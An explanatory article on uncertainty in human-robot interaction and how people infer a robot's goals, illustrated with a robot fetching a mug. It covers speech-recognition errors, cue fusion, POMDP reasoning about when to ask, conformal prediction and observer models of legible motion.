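# Uncertainty in human-robot interaction and how people infer a robot's goals

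## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots communicate and work together. Much of it concerns social robots, which are physical robots built to interact with people, such as receptionists, home helpers and companions. These robots act on incomplete and sometimes wrong information about their surroundings. People's information about the robot is similarly limited, because they can't see its software and have only its movements, words and lights to go by. Research on uncertainty in human-robot interaction covers both the robot's uncertainty and the person's.

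Suppose a person asks a home robot for the left of two mugs on a table, but a boiling kettle drowns out most of the word "left". The robot's speech software rates "left" as slightly more likely than "right", its planner picks a mug, and the arm begins to reach. At first the hand moves towards the gap between the mugs, so the person watching can't tell which mug the planner picked or that the choice was close.

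### Two claims

*Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2021) reviews 32 studies of robots and robot-like virtual agents that make their own workings easier for people to understand. Its section on methods opens with two statements. The first is that adding explanations to a robot is hard because uncertainty runs through the whole interaction, from perception through decision to action. The second is that anyone who designs such explanations has to consider explicitly whether people can correctly infer the robot's goals, intentions or actions from what they can observe. The paper cites no study for either statement and uses both as starting points.

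The statement about uncertainty concerns the robot. The statement about inference concerns the person, and the two can come apart. Give the robot perfect hearing, and a reach towards the gap still leaves the person guessing. Or let the robot announce "I am taking the right-hand mug": now the person knows the goal exactly, and the goal is wrong, because the robot misheard. (This is also the case where a correct inference is worth most, since the person can say "no, the other one" before the hand arrives.)

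The two claims also differ in what would count against them. The uncertainty claim describes how things are, so a stage of the interaction without uncertainty would be a counterexample. The inference claim is a requirement on designers, who could ignore it if people nearly always drew the right conclusion from a robot's cues.

### Explainability

Researchers use many words for a robot's capacity to make itself understood, including transparency, expressivity, legibility (roughly, how soon a movement gives away its goal) and predictability (how well a movement fits what people expect once they know the goal). Wallkötter and colleagues found the usage inconsistent, but noticed that the definitions share three features: they describe a capability of the robot, concern its internal workings, and take a human as the target. Building on these features, they define explainability as a robot's ability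 to give information about its inner workings through social cues, in a way that lets an observer infer how or why it behaves as it does.

The part of the definition after "such that" requires an observer who infers, and to that extent the inference claim is true by definition. A robot that displays its full table of probabilities on a screen behind the person's back has given out information, but by this definition it has explained nothing. How often people infer correctly, from which cues, and in what circumstances are open questions that experiments can settle.

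People may understand some of a robot's signals much better than others. In *What Does a Meow Mean?* (2026), participants met a robot cat in nine everyday scenarios and described in their own words what its sounds and lights meant. Designers had given the cat signals for both being petted and being picked up. Depending on the group, between 79 and 88 per cent of participants gave an acceptable reading of its reaction to being petted, but only between 6 and 13 per cent did so for its reaction to being picked up, even under a marking scheme that the researchers describe as lenient.

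People may also need to infer more than a robot's goal. *Understandable robots* includes not only intentions but also desires, knowledge, beliefs, emotions, perceptions, capabilities and limitations. In the kitchen, a person who can tell that the hand is going to the wrong mug may still want to know whether the robot misheard the request or failed to see the other mug, because the two problems have different remedies.

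### Cues, goals and actions

A cue is anything observable from which a person can infer something about the robot. Wallkötter and colleagues sort the cues in their studies mainly into speech, text, movement and imagery. An earlier typology by Hegel and colleagues uses the word more narrowly, with "signal" reserved for what a sender does to alter the receiver's behaviour and "cue" for any feature that a receiver can use as a guide. Holthaus, Schulz and colleagues reject that division for robots in *Communicative Robot Signals* (2023), because roboticists create a robot's appearance and behaviour at about the same time. The broad sense also suits the kitchen example better, because the person at the table cannot know which features anyone designed.

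The observer is the person who watches or works with the robot and draws inferences about it. The observer does not have to be the person who made the request. Someone who walks in halfway through sees the same arm but has not heard the word "mug", so they start with different expectations.

The robot's goal is the state it is working towards, here the requested mug standing in front of the person. Its intention is the plan it has chosen for reaching that state, here to grasp the left mug by the handle and carry it round the kettle. Its action is what it does at a given moment, such as moving the hand forward. The same action can serve many goals, since a robot that lifts a mug may be about to hand it over, wash it or clear the table. What counts as the goal also depends on the level at which the task is described. Gripping the handle is a goal for the software that controls the fingers,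 but it is also a means of fetching the mug, which is a means of giving somebody tea. An experimenter who asks participants what the robot is trying to do has to decide which of these answers to accept.

Wallkötter and colleagues also distinguish task actions, which advance the robot's goal, from communicative actions, which the robot directs at the person. The idea goes back to speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that treats an utterance as an action with an intent and an effect on the hearer's mind. Closing the gripper on the handle is a task action, while asking "The left one?" is a communicative action. A movement can be both, as when the arm swings left earlier than it needs to so that the person can see where it is heading.

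Hesitation is a good test of this double role because a robot can reach for the same mug with or without hesitating. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026) is a dataset of hesitant motion that dancers taught to robots, in which the functional goal stays fixed while the expression varies. It builds on work by Moon and colleagues, who recorded people hesitating when two of them reached for the same object, extracted a characteristic pattern of acceleration, and tested whether people could recognise it in a robot and tell it from an abrupt stop.

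*Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) rejects a basic assumption behind this vocabulary, that roboticists can build a meaning into a movement. On this view, even a wave or a nod has only a potential for meaning, and what it comes to mean depends on how the other party responds. If a robot arm pauses and the person draws back their own hand, the pause comes to mean "after you", but if the person takes no notice, it means little. This is a strong objection to any fixed dictionary of robot gestures. It is a weaker objection to the inference claim, which is only about whether people in a given situation reach the right conclusion about the robot. Researchers can check that without assuming that the gesture would mean the same elsewhere.

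### Chance and ignorance

The kettle noise raises a distinction that statisticians and machine-learning researchers draw between two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise, and epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure of both answers, but could find only the second in a reference work such as a dictionary.

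A single probability can hide which of them is at work. Suppose the speech software gives "left" a probability of one half, and let $\alpha$ be the share of cases in which a sound like this one really was "left". The software may have learned from thousands of recordings that $\alpha$ is 1/2. Or the speaker may be new to it, so that every value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Averaging over the possible values gives the same result both times:

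$$p(\text{left}) = \int_0^1 \alpha \, p(\alpha)\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the distinction with a coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias. More recordings of the new speaker might shift the estimate to, say, 0.9, whereas more recordings of the well-studied sound would leave it at 0.5. The difference matters when the robot can wait, look again or ask, but not when it has to grab a mug immediately.

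However, the boundary depends on what the learner can measure. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of data that overlap when the learner measures one feature but separate cleanly when it measures a second. Similarly, in the kitchen, more audio may never settle what the person said, but a camera that picks up where the person is pointing might. Chance, in this sense, means the uncertainty that remains after collecting more data *of the same kind*.

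Conversation also changes which uncertainty counts as reducible. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, write about chatbots that run on large language models, and observe that an underspecified request looks irreducibly ambiguous only until the system can ask the user a question. They conclude that the split between aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (reducible) uncertainty breaks down in interactive settings, and add that specialists disagree about it even in toy cases. For example, a learner that has narrowed the options to two opposite hypotheses has maximal epistemic uncertainty if it is measured by how far the hypotheses disagree, but almost none if it is measured by how many are left.

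Researchers do not use the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" consistently. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026), which also concerns software agents, applies "aleatoric" to disagreement between plausible readings of what the user wants, while many other researchers use disagreement between models to measure epistemic uncertainty. The paper's practical rule still applies to robots. If the best next action depends on how the request is read, the agent should ask the user. If the request is clear but the next action is still in doubt, it should check the world. A robot unsure whether it heard "left" or "right" should ask, and one unsure whether the left mug is behind the kettle should move its camera. For a robot, the distinction is most useful for deciding whether more data of the same kind, another sensor, or a question would help, or whether nothing would.

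### Why a robot is not a classifier

Much research on explaining AI systems concerns classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that a classifier can be confident but wrong, using a photograph that one labelled "typewriter keyboard" with 83 per cent certainty. An analyst can take time to find out why, because the photograph does not change. The classifier also has no body for the analyst to misread. Some models, such as linear ones, are simple enough to understand directly. For others, Wallkötter and colleagues note, researchers add an explanation afterwards, such as a visualisation or a translation into ordinary language.

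A robot's body gives off signals whether or not anybody designed them. Holthaus and colleagues call the undesigned ones consequential, and cite a maxim of the communication theorist Paul Watzlawick and his co-workers that one "cannot not communicate". In their example, a Fetch robot (a wheeled research robot with one arm) turned in a circle to reset its navigation software, and onlookers thought it was confused or especially careful. Motor noise can suggest damage. If the arm stops over the table because the vision software needs another second, a person may see reluctance.

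Some experimental evidence suggests that people cannot simply switch this reading off. Erel, Shem Tov and colleagues (2019), in *Robots are Always Social*, used a robot that resembles neither human nor animal, a dome with a small ball rolling over it. Their 24 participants sorted videos of the ball by direction, front or back, and sorted words by whether they expressed willingness or unwillingness to interact, using the same two keys for both tasks. The instructions did not call for a social reading of the ball. Yet participants were slower at both tasks when "to the front" shared a key with unwillingness than when it shared one with willingness, and a 100-dollar reward for high performance did not remove the effect. The sample was small, and the researchers point out that they tested only one robot, on video. The result also concerns a crude association between willingness to interact and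 movement towards or away from the viewer. It makes it likely that the person in the kitchen will read some meaning into the reach, but it does not show that they will read it correctly. *It was Tragic* (2025), a study of how people respond when a robot shuts down, cites this experiment alongside one in which people read social meaning into the movement of an automatic door.

A communicative action can come before, during or after the task action, as Wallkötter and colleagues note, and the timing matters in the kitchen. "I took the right-hand mug because I heard 'right'" may be an accurate explanation, but it is useless to a person who has already reached for the same mug and bumped into the robot's hand. People near a moving robot often have to act before any explanation arrives, so they rely on its movement. Until the software has selected a mug, there may not be a settled goal for them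 to infer.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on the two claims, and they have different uses. Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, such as which movements would be informative if observers reasoned in a certain way. Experiments are needed to test whether people do reason that way.

In many experiments, people only watch a robot, either in person or in a video or simulation. This lets researchers vary one cue and hold the rest constant, but it makes the cue seem more effective than it would be for someone busy with another task, because participants can give it their full attention. For this reason, Wallkötter and colleagues regard tests in which a person and a robot do a task together as the "gold standard", though they found fewer of them. Other studies describe a robot in words and ask people for their opinions. This can expose a bad design early,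 but it is a weaker basis for a final judgment.

Observation in public places shows what people do when no experimenter has set them a task. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), people who encountered a robot's errors outside the laboratory volunteered information beyond the immediate problem, and after repeated errors some called the robot names and walked away. Such reactions show where a person's mental model, their picture of what the robot can do, knows and wants, did not match what the robot did. Because many things vary at once in public places, it is harder to tell which cue misled them.

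Surveys and reviews cover more research, but their conclusions are affected by faults in the studies they include. A review can count how often explanations helped, but the count depends on finding the right studies. This is difficult because researchers in this field use one word for different ideas and different words for the same idea. Wallkötter and colleagues searched by keyword and acknowledge that they cannot guarantee they found every relevant study.

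## How uncertainty arises in a robot's perception, decisions and actions

A robot asked to fetch the left mug has to hear the request, choose a mug and grasp it. Researchers have measured how often robots fail at each of these steps, but they have seldom measured all three on the same robot.

### Perception

Researchers usually score speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, misses or adds, divided by the number the person said. Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (*Talking to Robots*, 2025) tested four leading recognisers on eight public sets of recordings that cover conditions a robot is likely to meet. Error rates were no more than 11 per cent for accented speech, but 18 to 24 per cent for spontaneous speech and 19 to 31 per cent for noisy speech. For children and older speakers, even the best recogniser had an error rate of 48 per cent.

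On recordings of children with a cleft lip and palate, the lowest word error rate was 170 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent because recognisers sometimes output words that the speaker did not say, and this happened especially when the speaker had said only one word. Commands to robots are also short. An average over all words can hide a serious error, because only one word matters in the request for the left mug.

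*SigmaCollab* (2025) recorded people using an assistant for physical tasks, not a robot. The assistant's small speech recogniser, running live, had a word error rate of 20 per cent. The software that detects when someone is speaking was also wrong for a total time equal to 12 per cent of the speech's duration.

Mobile robots have further problems. Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues (2026), in *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces*, built a listening system for small wheeled robots and demonstrated it at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka. One robot's microphones were on its head, so they changed direction whenever it turned to look at someone, and they also picked up sound from its own loudspeaker. The vision software often mistook the robots for people until the team retrained it. These mistakes could also affect what the system heard, because it used people's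 tracked positions to choose which direction to listen in.

People also show what they want by looking and reaching. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence-Aware Multimodal Fusion Framework for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration*, trained software to predict which machine part a person was about to pick up, so that a robot arm could fetch it. The software was right 43 per cent of the time using gaze alone, 76 per cent using body posture alone, and about 92 per cent using gaze, posture, hand motion and the positions of the objects together.

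That last figure overstates how accurate the software would be with someone new. There were only five participants, and the researchers divided each person's recordings at random between training and testing, so the software had already been trained on the movements of everyone in the test. When they trained it on four people and tested it on the fifth, accuracy was above 73 per cent for most parts and peaked at 93 per cent.

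As the software processed more of each movement, its prediction accuracy rose from 35 to 89 per cent. In an assembly trial, the robot arm started moving when the person's movement was 60 to 80 per cent complete. Waiting for the whole movement would have made the prediction more reliable, but the person would already have been holding the part by then.

### Combining speech, gesture and gaze

A robot can reduce its doubt by combining cues. If the cues $c_1, \dots, c_k$ are independent of each other once the goal $g$ is fixed, the calculation is a simple product:

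$$P(g \mid c_1, \dots, c_k) \propto P(g) \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(c_i \mid g)$$

Suppose the speech software favours "left" by 0.8 to 0.2, and the person's glance favours it by 0.7 to 0.3. If both mugs were equally likely at first, the combined probability of "left" is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06), or about 0.90. If the glance had favoured the right-hand mug by the same margin, the probability of "left" would be 0.63.

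Trick and colleagues used a product of this kind to combine speech, gesture, gaze and nearby objects for an assistive robot. When Liu and colleagues applied the same rule to their own data, it was right 88 per cent of the time. Their own method, which also gives less weight to a cue when confidence in it is low, was right 92 per cent of the time. The best single cue was right 76 per cent of the time, so most of the gain seems to have come from combining cues rather than from weighting them by confidence.

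However, cues often fail together. Three of the four kinds of evidence in that experiment came from a depth camera. In this part of the study, accuracy fell from 88 per cent without interference to 77 when something hid the participant's face, 43 when it hid the upper body and 30 when it hid the whole body. Adding a cue from the same camera therefore helps less than the product suggests, and a cue from a different sensor may help more.

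### Decision

Several goals can fit the same evidence even when the sensors work perfectly. Cooke, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating uncertainty*, give the example of a self-driving car that meets two human drivers at a junction. One may turn left or go straight on, and the other may give way or turn left, so there are four combinations, each with its own spread of possible speeds and positions. With ten such drivers there would be 1,024 combinations. A planner that considered every possibility at a busy crossing might take hours, and by then its answer would be out of date. Practical planners therefore have to simplify and can leave out what actually happens.

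Cooke and colleagues describe acting on partial information as inference followed by a risk-weighted choice. Two robots with the same belief can therefore behave differently. At a junction, one car drives on because the other driver will probably give way, while a more cautious car stops until the other driver's intention is clear. Caution can also cause failures, as in another of their examples, where a car that plans for the worst case on a motorway keeps missing its exit because it can never be sure of a safe gap.

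The robot may also be wrong about what the person values. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, argues that a robot shouldn't take its objective as given, because people are bad at specifying what they want. It should treat the person's behaviour as evidence instead. If $\theta$ stands for what the person values and $u$ for what the person does, the robot updates its belief by

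$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, P(u \mid \theta)$$

where actions that serve $\theta$ better are exponentially more likely. If the person keeps moving a chipped mug to the back of the cupboard, the robot should gradually conclude that they would rather not drink from it. The weakness is in $P(u \mid \theta)$, which assumes that people act at least roughly in line with their own interests. Someone who reaches for the nearest mug out of habit gives misleading evidence.

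Uncertainty is easier to manage when a robot's software can detect it. Neural networks commonly end with a softmax function, which turns raw scores into numbers that add up to one. Programmers read these numbers as probabilities, but Cooke and colleagues note that the estimates tend to be overconfident. The problem is likely to be worst in unfamiliar conditions, such as when a model trained on British traffic is used where people drive on the right.

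A model can also become confidently wrong when a person changes their mind. In *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, Jain and Argall had 12 novices steer a robot arm with a joystick while software inferred which object they wanted. One method they compared used the whole path since the start of the movement. It was often the quickest to identify a goal, but when users switched to another object partway through, it assigned high probabilities to wrong goals.

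### Action

After choosing a mug, the robot still has to grip the handle. Many recent robots do this with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction to movements. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared test of such models on real robots. One version has 30 tasks across four types of robot. In that version's generalist track, one model has to handle all the tasks for a given robot. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) gives a success rate on this track of 45 per cent for its own model and 37 per cent for the next best.

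The same model had an average progress score of about 60 out of 100. *StarVLA-α* (2026) explains that this score gives credit for completing part of a task, whereas success requires completing all of it. Partial credit helps engineers distinguish a model that nearly succeeds from one that never starts, but it can mislead the person at the table, because a mug that the robot lifts and then drops is worse than one it never touched.

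Success rates are higher when developers train a model for the particular tasks in the test. *LM-X* (2026) tested its model on seven tasks using four types of robot, with 20 trials per task. The model succeeded in 73.5 per cent of trials, compared with 51 and 36 per cent for two rival models trained on the same data. Its success rate ranged from 40 per cent on one task to 90 per cent on two others. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a model averaged 92.5 per cent on short one-armed tasks like those in its training, compared with 77.5 per cent for a baseline. In both papers, the developers were testing their own models.

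The numbers of trials are also small. A result of 16 successes in 20 is compatible with a true success rate from about 56 to 94 per cent. Both models in *Beyond Data Scaling* took a carrot out of a pot in all ten trials, but a robot that fails one time in four would still do this about 6 per cent of the time. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the claim that uncertainty runs through every stage.

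A robot's performance can fall when conditions change. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested ACT, a method that learns by imitating demonstrations and is not built on a large language model. ACT succeeded in 18 per cent of trials under familiar conditions and 8 per cent under unfamiliar ones.

A single success rate doesn't show why a robot failed. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), which uses a low-cost robot arm, separates semantic failures from execution failures and also measures recovery. In the kitchen, confidently reaching for the wrong mug would be a semantic failure, and letting the right one slip would be an execution failure. *RoboDojo* (2026) compares learned models with three human experts, who control the simulated robot through virtual-reality equipment and are judged by the same success criteria. If the experts also fail a task, the problem may be the controls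 or the robot's body rather than the learned model.

Some action errors arise after the software has issued a correct command. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that soft robots deform and recoil, so the surface that touches a person or object may not move as commanded. They also list delayed feedback as one reason active safety systems fail. If the person slides the mug a few centimetres while the arm is moving, a late camera image will send the gripper to where the handle was.

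### How errors combine

Suppose a robot hears correctly 90 per cent of the time, chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time and grasps correctly 90 per cent of the time. If the three are independent, it succeeds in

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

or about 73 per cent of attempts. But they are rarely independent, and the three rates alone don't fix the answer. If steam fills the kitchen on one attempt in ten, and every stage fails then and only then, the robot succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If each stage fails on a different tenth of the attempts, it succeeds only 70 per cent of the time. Without any chance to recover, every other pattern of failure falls between these two figures.

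When failures share a cause, the robot's overall success rate is higher than it would be if they were independent, because more of the failures occur on the same attempts. But if that cause is steam, the robot will still fail nearly every time in a steamy kitchen.

Errors also pass from one stage to the next. If the robot mishears "left" as "right", a flawless planner and a flawless gripper will deliver the wrong mug. It is then unclear what the later stages' 90 per cent means. A laboratory may have measured grasping with the correct mug already marked, in which case the figure describes what happens *after* perception and choice have gone well. The exact rule is

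$$P(\text{success}) = P(H)\, P(C \mid H)\, P(G \mid H, C)$$

for hearing, choosing and grasping, and it needs no assumption of independence. The difficulty is that researchers seldom know the conditional rates for the place where the robot will work.

Recovering from errors raises the robot's overall success rate. If the robot notices a failed grasp and tries once more with the same chance of success, the success rate for grasping rises from 90 to 99 per cent, and the overall rate, assuming independence, rises from 73 to 80 per cent. Recovery also works across stages. Dragan describes an online experiment in which 234 people solved route-planning puzzles with a robot avatar. The pair finished significantly faster when the robot recalculated its plan after each of the person's moves than when it kept its original plan. The robot often predicted the person's moves wrongly in its first plan,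 but it had time to correct the plan.

### When asking is worth the trouble

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model for choosing actions when the state of the world is known only through unreliable observations. In the mug case, the state is which mug the person wants, the left or the right. The robot can take the left mug, take the right mug, ask again or decline. Its observations are the recogniser's outputs, "left" and "right".

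The model also needs the probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ turns state $s$ into $s'$, the probability $O(o \mid s', a)$ of observation $o$ in the new state, and a reward for each action in each state. Because the robot cannot see the state, it keeps a belief $b(s)$, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a) \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'', a) \sum_s T(s'' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}$$

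The sum in the numerator updates the old belief to account for possible changes in the state. For each state, the robot multiplies this sum by the probability of the observation given that state, then divides by the denominator so that the new probabilities add up to one.

Say the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in each mug, the recogniser is right 80 per cent of the time, and the person doesn't change their mind. After the robot hears "left", its belief in the left mug is

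$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8$$

If it asks again and hears "left" again, the same calculation starting from 0.8 gives 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. If it hears "right" instead, the two reports cancel out and the belief returns to 0.5.

Now let the right choice of mug be worth +1 and the wrong one −4, perhaps because the wrong one is full of hot tea. Declining is worth 0 and asking again costs 0.2. Acting after one hearing has an expected value of

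$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-4) = 0$$

which is no better than declining. If the robot asks, the second report will agree with the first with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The robot then acts on a belief of 0.94, which is worth about 0.71. With probability 0.32 the reports conflict and the robot declines. Asking is therefore worth

$$0.68 \times 0.706 + 0.32 \times 0 - 0.2 = 0.28$$

so the robot should ask. (If it may go on asking after a conflict, the value rises slightly, to about 0.32.)

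The result depends on the stakes, because asking is useful only when the answer might improve the robot's decision. If the penalty for taking the wrong mug is only 1 instead of 4, acting at once is worth 0.6, while asking is worth 0.4. A second hearing would then add nothing even if asking carried no penalty, because no answer could make another option better than taking the left mug.

Jain and Argall use the same kind of update for their robot arm, and allow a 10 per cent chance at each step that the user has switched goals. Allowing for that chance between the two hearings in the kitchen would lower the final belief from 0.94 to 0.92. A wrong estimate of the recogniser's accuracy is the larger danger. If the recogniser is right only 60 per cent of the time for a particular child, two agreeing reports justify a belief of just 0.69 and taking the mug is worth about −0.54, but the robot still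 calculates 0.94 and takes it. Repetition may also fail to help if the kettle drowns out the same word each time, because the second report then partly duplicates the first.

### How robots estimate doubt and ask for help

A robot needs some measure of its uncertainty before it can decide to ask. Jain and Argall subtract the probability of the second most likely goal from that of the most likely one. If the difference is below 30 percentage points, their robot arm gives no assistance, because helping the person towards the wrong object can be worse than not helping. Above that, the robot takes more control as the difference grows, up to 70 per cent.

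Uncertainty takes more work to estimate in neural networks, because the probabilities they output may be too high. One method trains several networks and compares their outputs. Another, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same input through randomly altered versions of one network. Differences between the outputs suggest uncertainty, but networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore recommend checking confidence against observed accuracy, which requires cases where the correct answer is known.

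Conformal prediction uses such a record to produce a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose the designer wants 90 per cent and has 99 requests with known answers. For each request, the designer computes a score for how badly the model's prediction fits the right answer, such as one minus the probability the model gave it. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold $\hat{q}$. When a new request $x$ arrives, the robot keeps every option $y$ that fits at least that well:

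$$C(x) = \{\, y : 1 - p(y \mid x) \le \hat{q} \,\}$$

If the new request is of the same kind as the old ones, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls in the first 90 places at least 90 per cent of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly inflated, although a poor model will produce large sets of possible answers.

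*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how KnowNo, a robot planner published by Ren and colleagues in 2023, uses these sets to decide when to ask for help. If the set contains one option, the robot acts. If it contains several, the robot asks a person. With a threshold of 0.7, a robot that gives the left mug a score of 0.8 and the right mug 0.2 keeps only the left mug in the set and picks it up. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.4, it keeps both and asks.

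The POMDP robot with the same belief of 0.8 would have asked, because it took the hot tea into account. The conformal rule controls how often the set misses the right option, regardless of how much harm a miss would do. For dangerous tasks, a designer can require the set to include the right option more often, but the robot then asks more questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) tries to reduce these questions by training the language model to produce smaller sets, and reports fewer requests for help than the methods it was compared with. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) deals with requests that fit several options. Its score penalises the model for leaving out any suitable option, so that the robot asks about all of them instead of guessing what the user had in mind.

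The guarantee has serious limits. It is an average over all requests, so a robot could include the right option 95 per cent of the time for adults and 45 per cent of the time for children, and still meet a 90 per cent target if nine requests in ten came from adults. It also requires new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that exchangeability is less plausible in a sequence of decisions. Once the robot has moved one mug, its next view of the table depends on that move.

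Predicting other people's movements is another difficult case. Cooke and colleagues report that researchers have so far applied conformal bounds only to forecasts with a single main outcome, not to those where a driver might turn or go straight. Computing power is less of an obstacle. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) describes a version that runs on a small computer mounted on a mobile robot and uses less than 30 watts.

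Pagliarani and colleagues propose a similar check for physical safety. For each possible action, the robot predicts a lower bound on its safety margin, and the true margin should fall below this bound in no more than a chosen share of test trials. The robot takes the action only if the bound is positive, and otherwise uses a prepared fallback. They also call for tests of whether the robot becomes less cautious once its uncertainty has passed, because a robot that keeps stopping is not a useful partner.

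A robot might also learn from people's faces and voices that it has made an error. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, 49 people used a coffee-making robot in a public setting, and their reactions to its errors were rich but noisy. The dataset in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025) covers 42 people talking with a social robot or a voice assistant, and they did not react to every error. So if a person doesn't react, that is weak evidence that the robot fetched the right mug.

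### The person's own uncertainty

All of this treats the person as someone who knows what they want. Leusmann, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction*, add the person's side and arrange the whole exchange as a loop of six steps:

1. Human input uncertainty concerns how well the person understands the doubt that the robot expresses.
2. Human uncertainty is the person's doubt about their own actions, as when they can't decide between the mugs.
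3. Human output uncertainty concerns how well the person expresses that doubt, for instance with a shrug or a drawn-out "um".
4. Robot input uncertainty concerns how well the robot picks up those signs.
5. Robot uncertainty is the robot's doubt about whether it has understood the world correctly.
6. Robot output uncertainty concerns how well the robot expresses its doubt, which brings the loop back to the person.

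A better speech recogniser would not remove all the uncertainty in this loop. If the person says "the left one, I think", the robot can transcribe the words perfectly and still have a doubtful request, because the person is unsure. Repeating the question would get the same answer, but telling the person which mug is clean might help them decide. The robot can also miss doubt that a person expresses plainly, because the software that interprets faces and gestures makes errors.

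Leusmann and colleagues propose the loop, drawing on earlier studies for its parts. They did not test experimentally whether these six steps are the right ones or whether using them helps designers build better robots. Experiments are needed to determine how people interpret a robot's pause or question.

Leusmann and colleagues are too optimistic when they write that a robot's uncertainty, unlike a person's, can be directly "measured" as the accuracy of its prediction. A network's output is easy to read, but it indicates little about accuracy until somebody has compared it with results. The loop they propose also has no separate step for physical execution, although a robot may understand a request and express its confidence perfectly and still drop a mug.

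## Formal models of how an observer infers a robot's goal

An observer model describes how a person draws conclusions about a robot from cues, such as working out which mug it has picked from the way its arm moves. A designer can use the model to calculate which movement should reveal the robot's goal soonest. Researchers use much the same mathematics for the reverse problem, where a robot has to work out which mug a person wants from a word they say.

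### The expectation of efficiency

Psychologists distinguish between inferring a goal from an action and inferring an action from a goal. For example, someone who sees coffee beans going into a grinder expects a cup of coffee, and someone who knows that a friend wants coffee expects the beans to go into the grinder. According to Csibra and Gergely, both inferences depend on a principle of rational action, the expectation that an agent will reach its goal efficiently. Infants show surprise when an action doesn't fit its goal, and there is some evidence that people apply the principle to robots too.

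To use this principle, a designer has to decide what "efficient" means to the person watching. Designers usually do this with a cost function $C$, which assigns every path a number that is lower for more efficient paths. If the person expects the hand to go directly to the mug, $C$ can simply be path length. If they also expect it to stay clear of the boiling kettle, $C$ must also be higher for paths that pass near the kettle. $C$ describes what the observer *expects* the robot to minimise, which may differ from what its planner minimises.

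*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) uses the two inferences to separate two properties that roboticists had often conflated. Predictability depends on the inference from goal to action, while legibility depends on the inference from action to goal, which the observer should be able to make quickly and confidently. For example, your friends expect your diary to be in your everyday scrawl, so the scrawl is predictable, but it may not be legible to them.

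### From movement to probability

Suppose the hand starts at $S$ and has reached $Q$, and let $\xi_{S \to Q}$ be the path it took. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is heading for goal $G$:

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \propto P(\xi_{S \to Q} \mid G)\, P(G)$$

$P(G)$ is what the observer believed before the hand moved. The other term is the probability of seeing this movement if $G$ were the goal, and this is where the expectation of efficiency comes in. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give each complete path a probability that falls exponentially with its cost:

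$$P(\xi) \propto \exp(-C[\xi])$$

The shortest path to a goal is the most probable, but a slightly longer one is only slightly less probable, so a small deviation doesn't rule out that goal.

The observer has seen only the beginning of the path. The probability of that beginning, given $G$, is the share of all paths to $G$ that start this way, with each path weighted by its probability. Nobody can add up every possible path, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each sum using the cheapest path in it. They arrive at

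$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \frac{\exp(-C[\xi_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q))}{\exp(-V_G(S))}\, P(G)$$

where $V_G(q)$ is the lowest cost of getting from $q$ to $G$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The fraction compares the cost of reaching $G$ by way of the observed movement with the cost of the best path from the start. Researchers still use this formula. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), for example, adopts it as a measure of how strongly a robot's movement suggests its goal.

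The cost of the movement so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out of the formula, leaving $V_G(S) - V_G(Q)$, the progress that the hand has made towards each goal. With path length as the cost, the observer is judging how much closer the hand has come to each mug.

### Scores for predictability and legibility

Dragan and Srinivasa score the predictability of a whole path by its cost:

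$$\text{Predictability}(\xi) = \exp(-C[\xi])$$

Their score for legibility is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal $G^*$ as the movement unfolds:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \int_0^T w(t)\, p(t)\, dt$$

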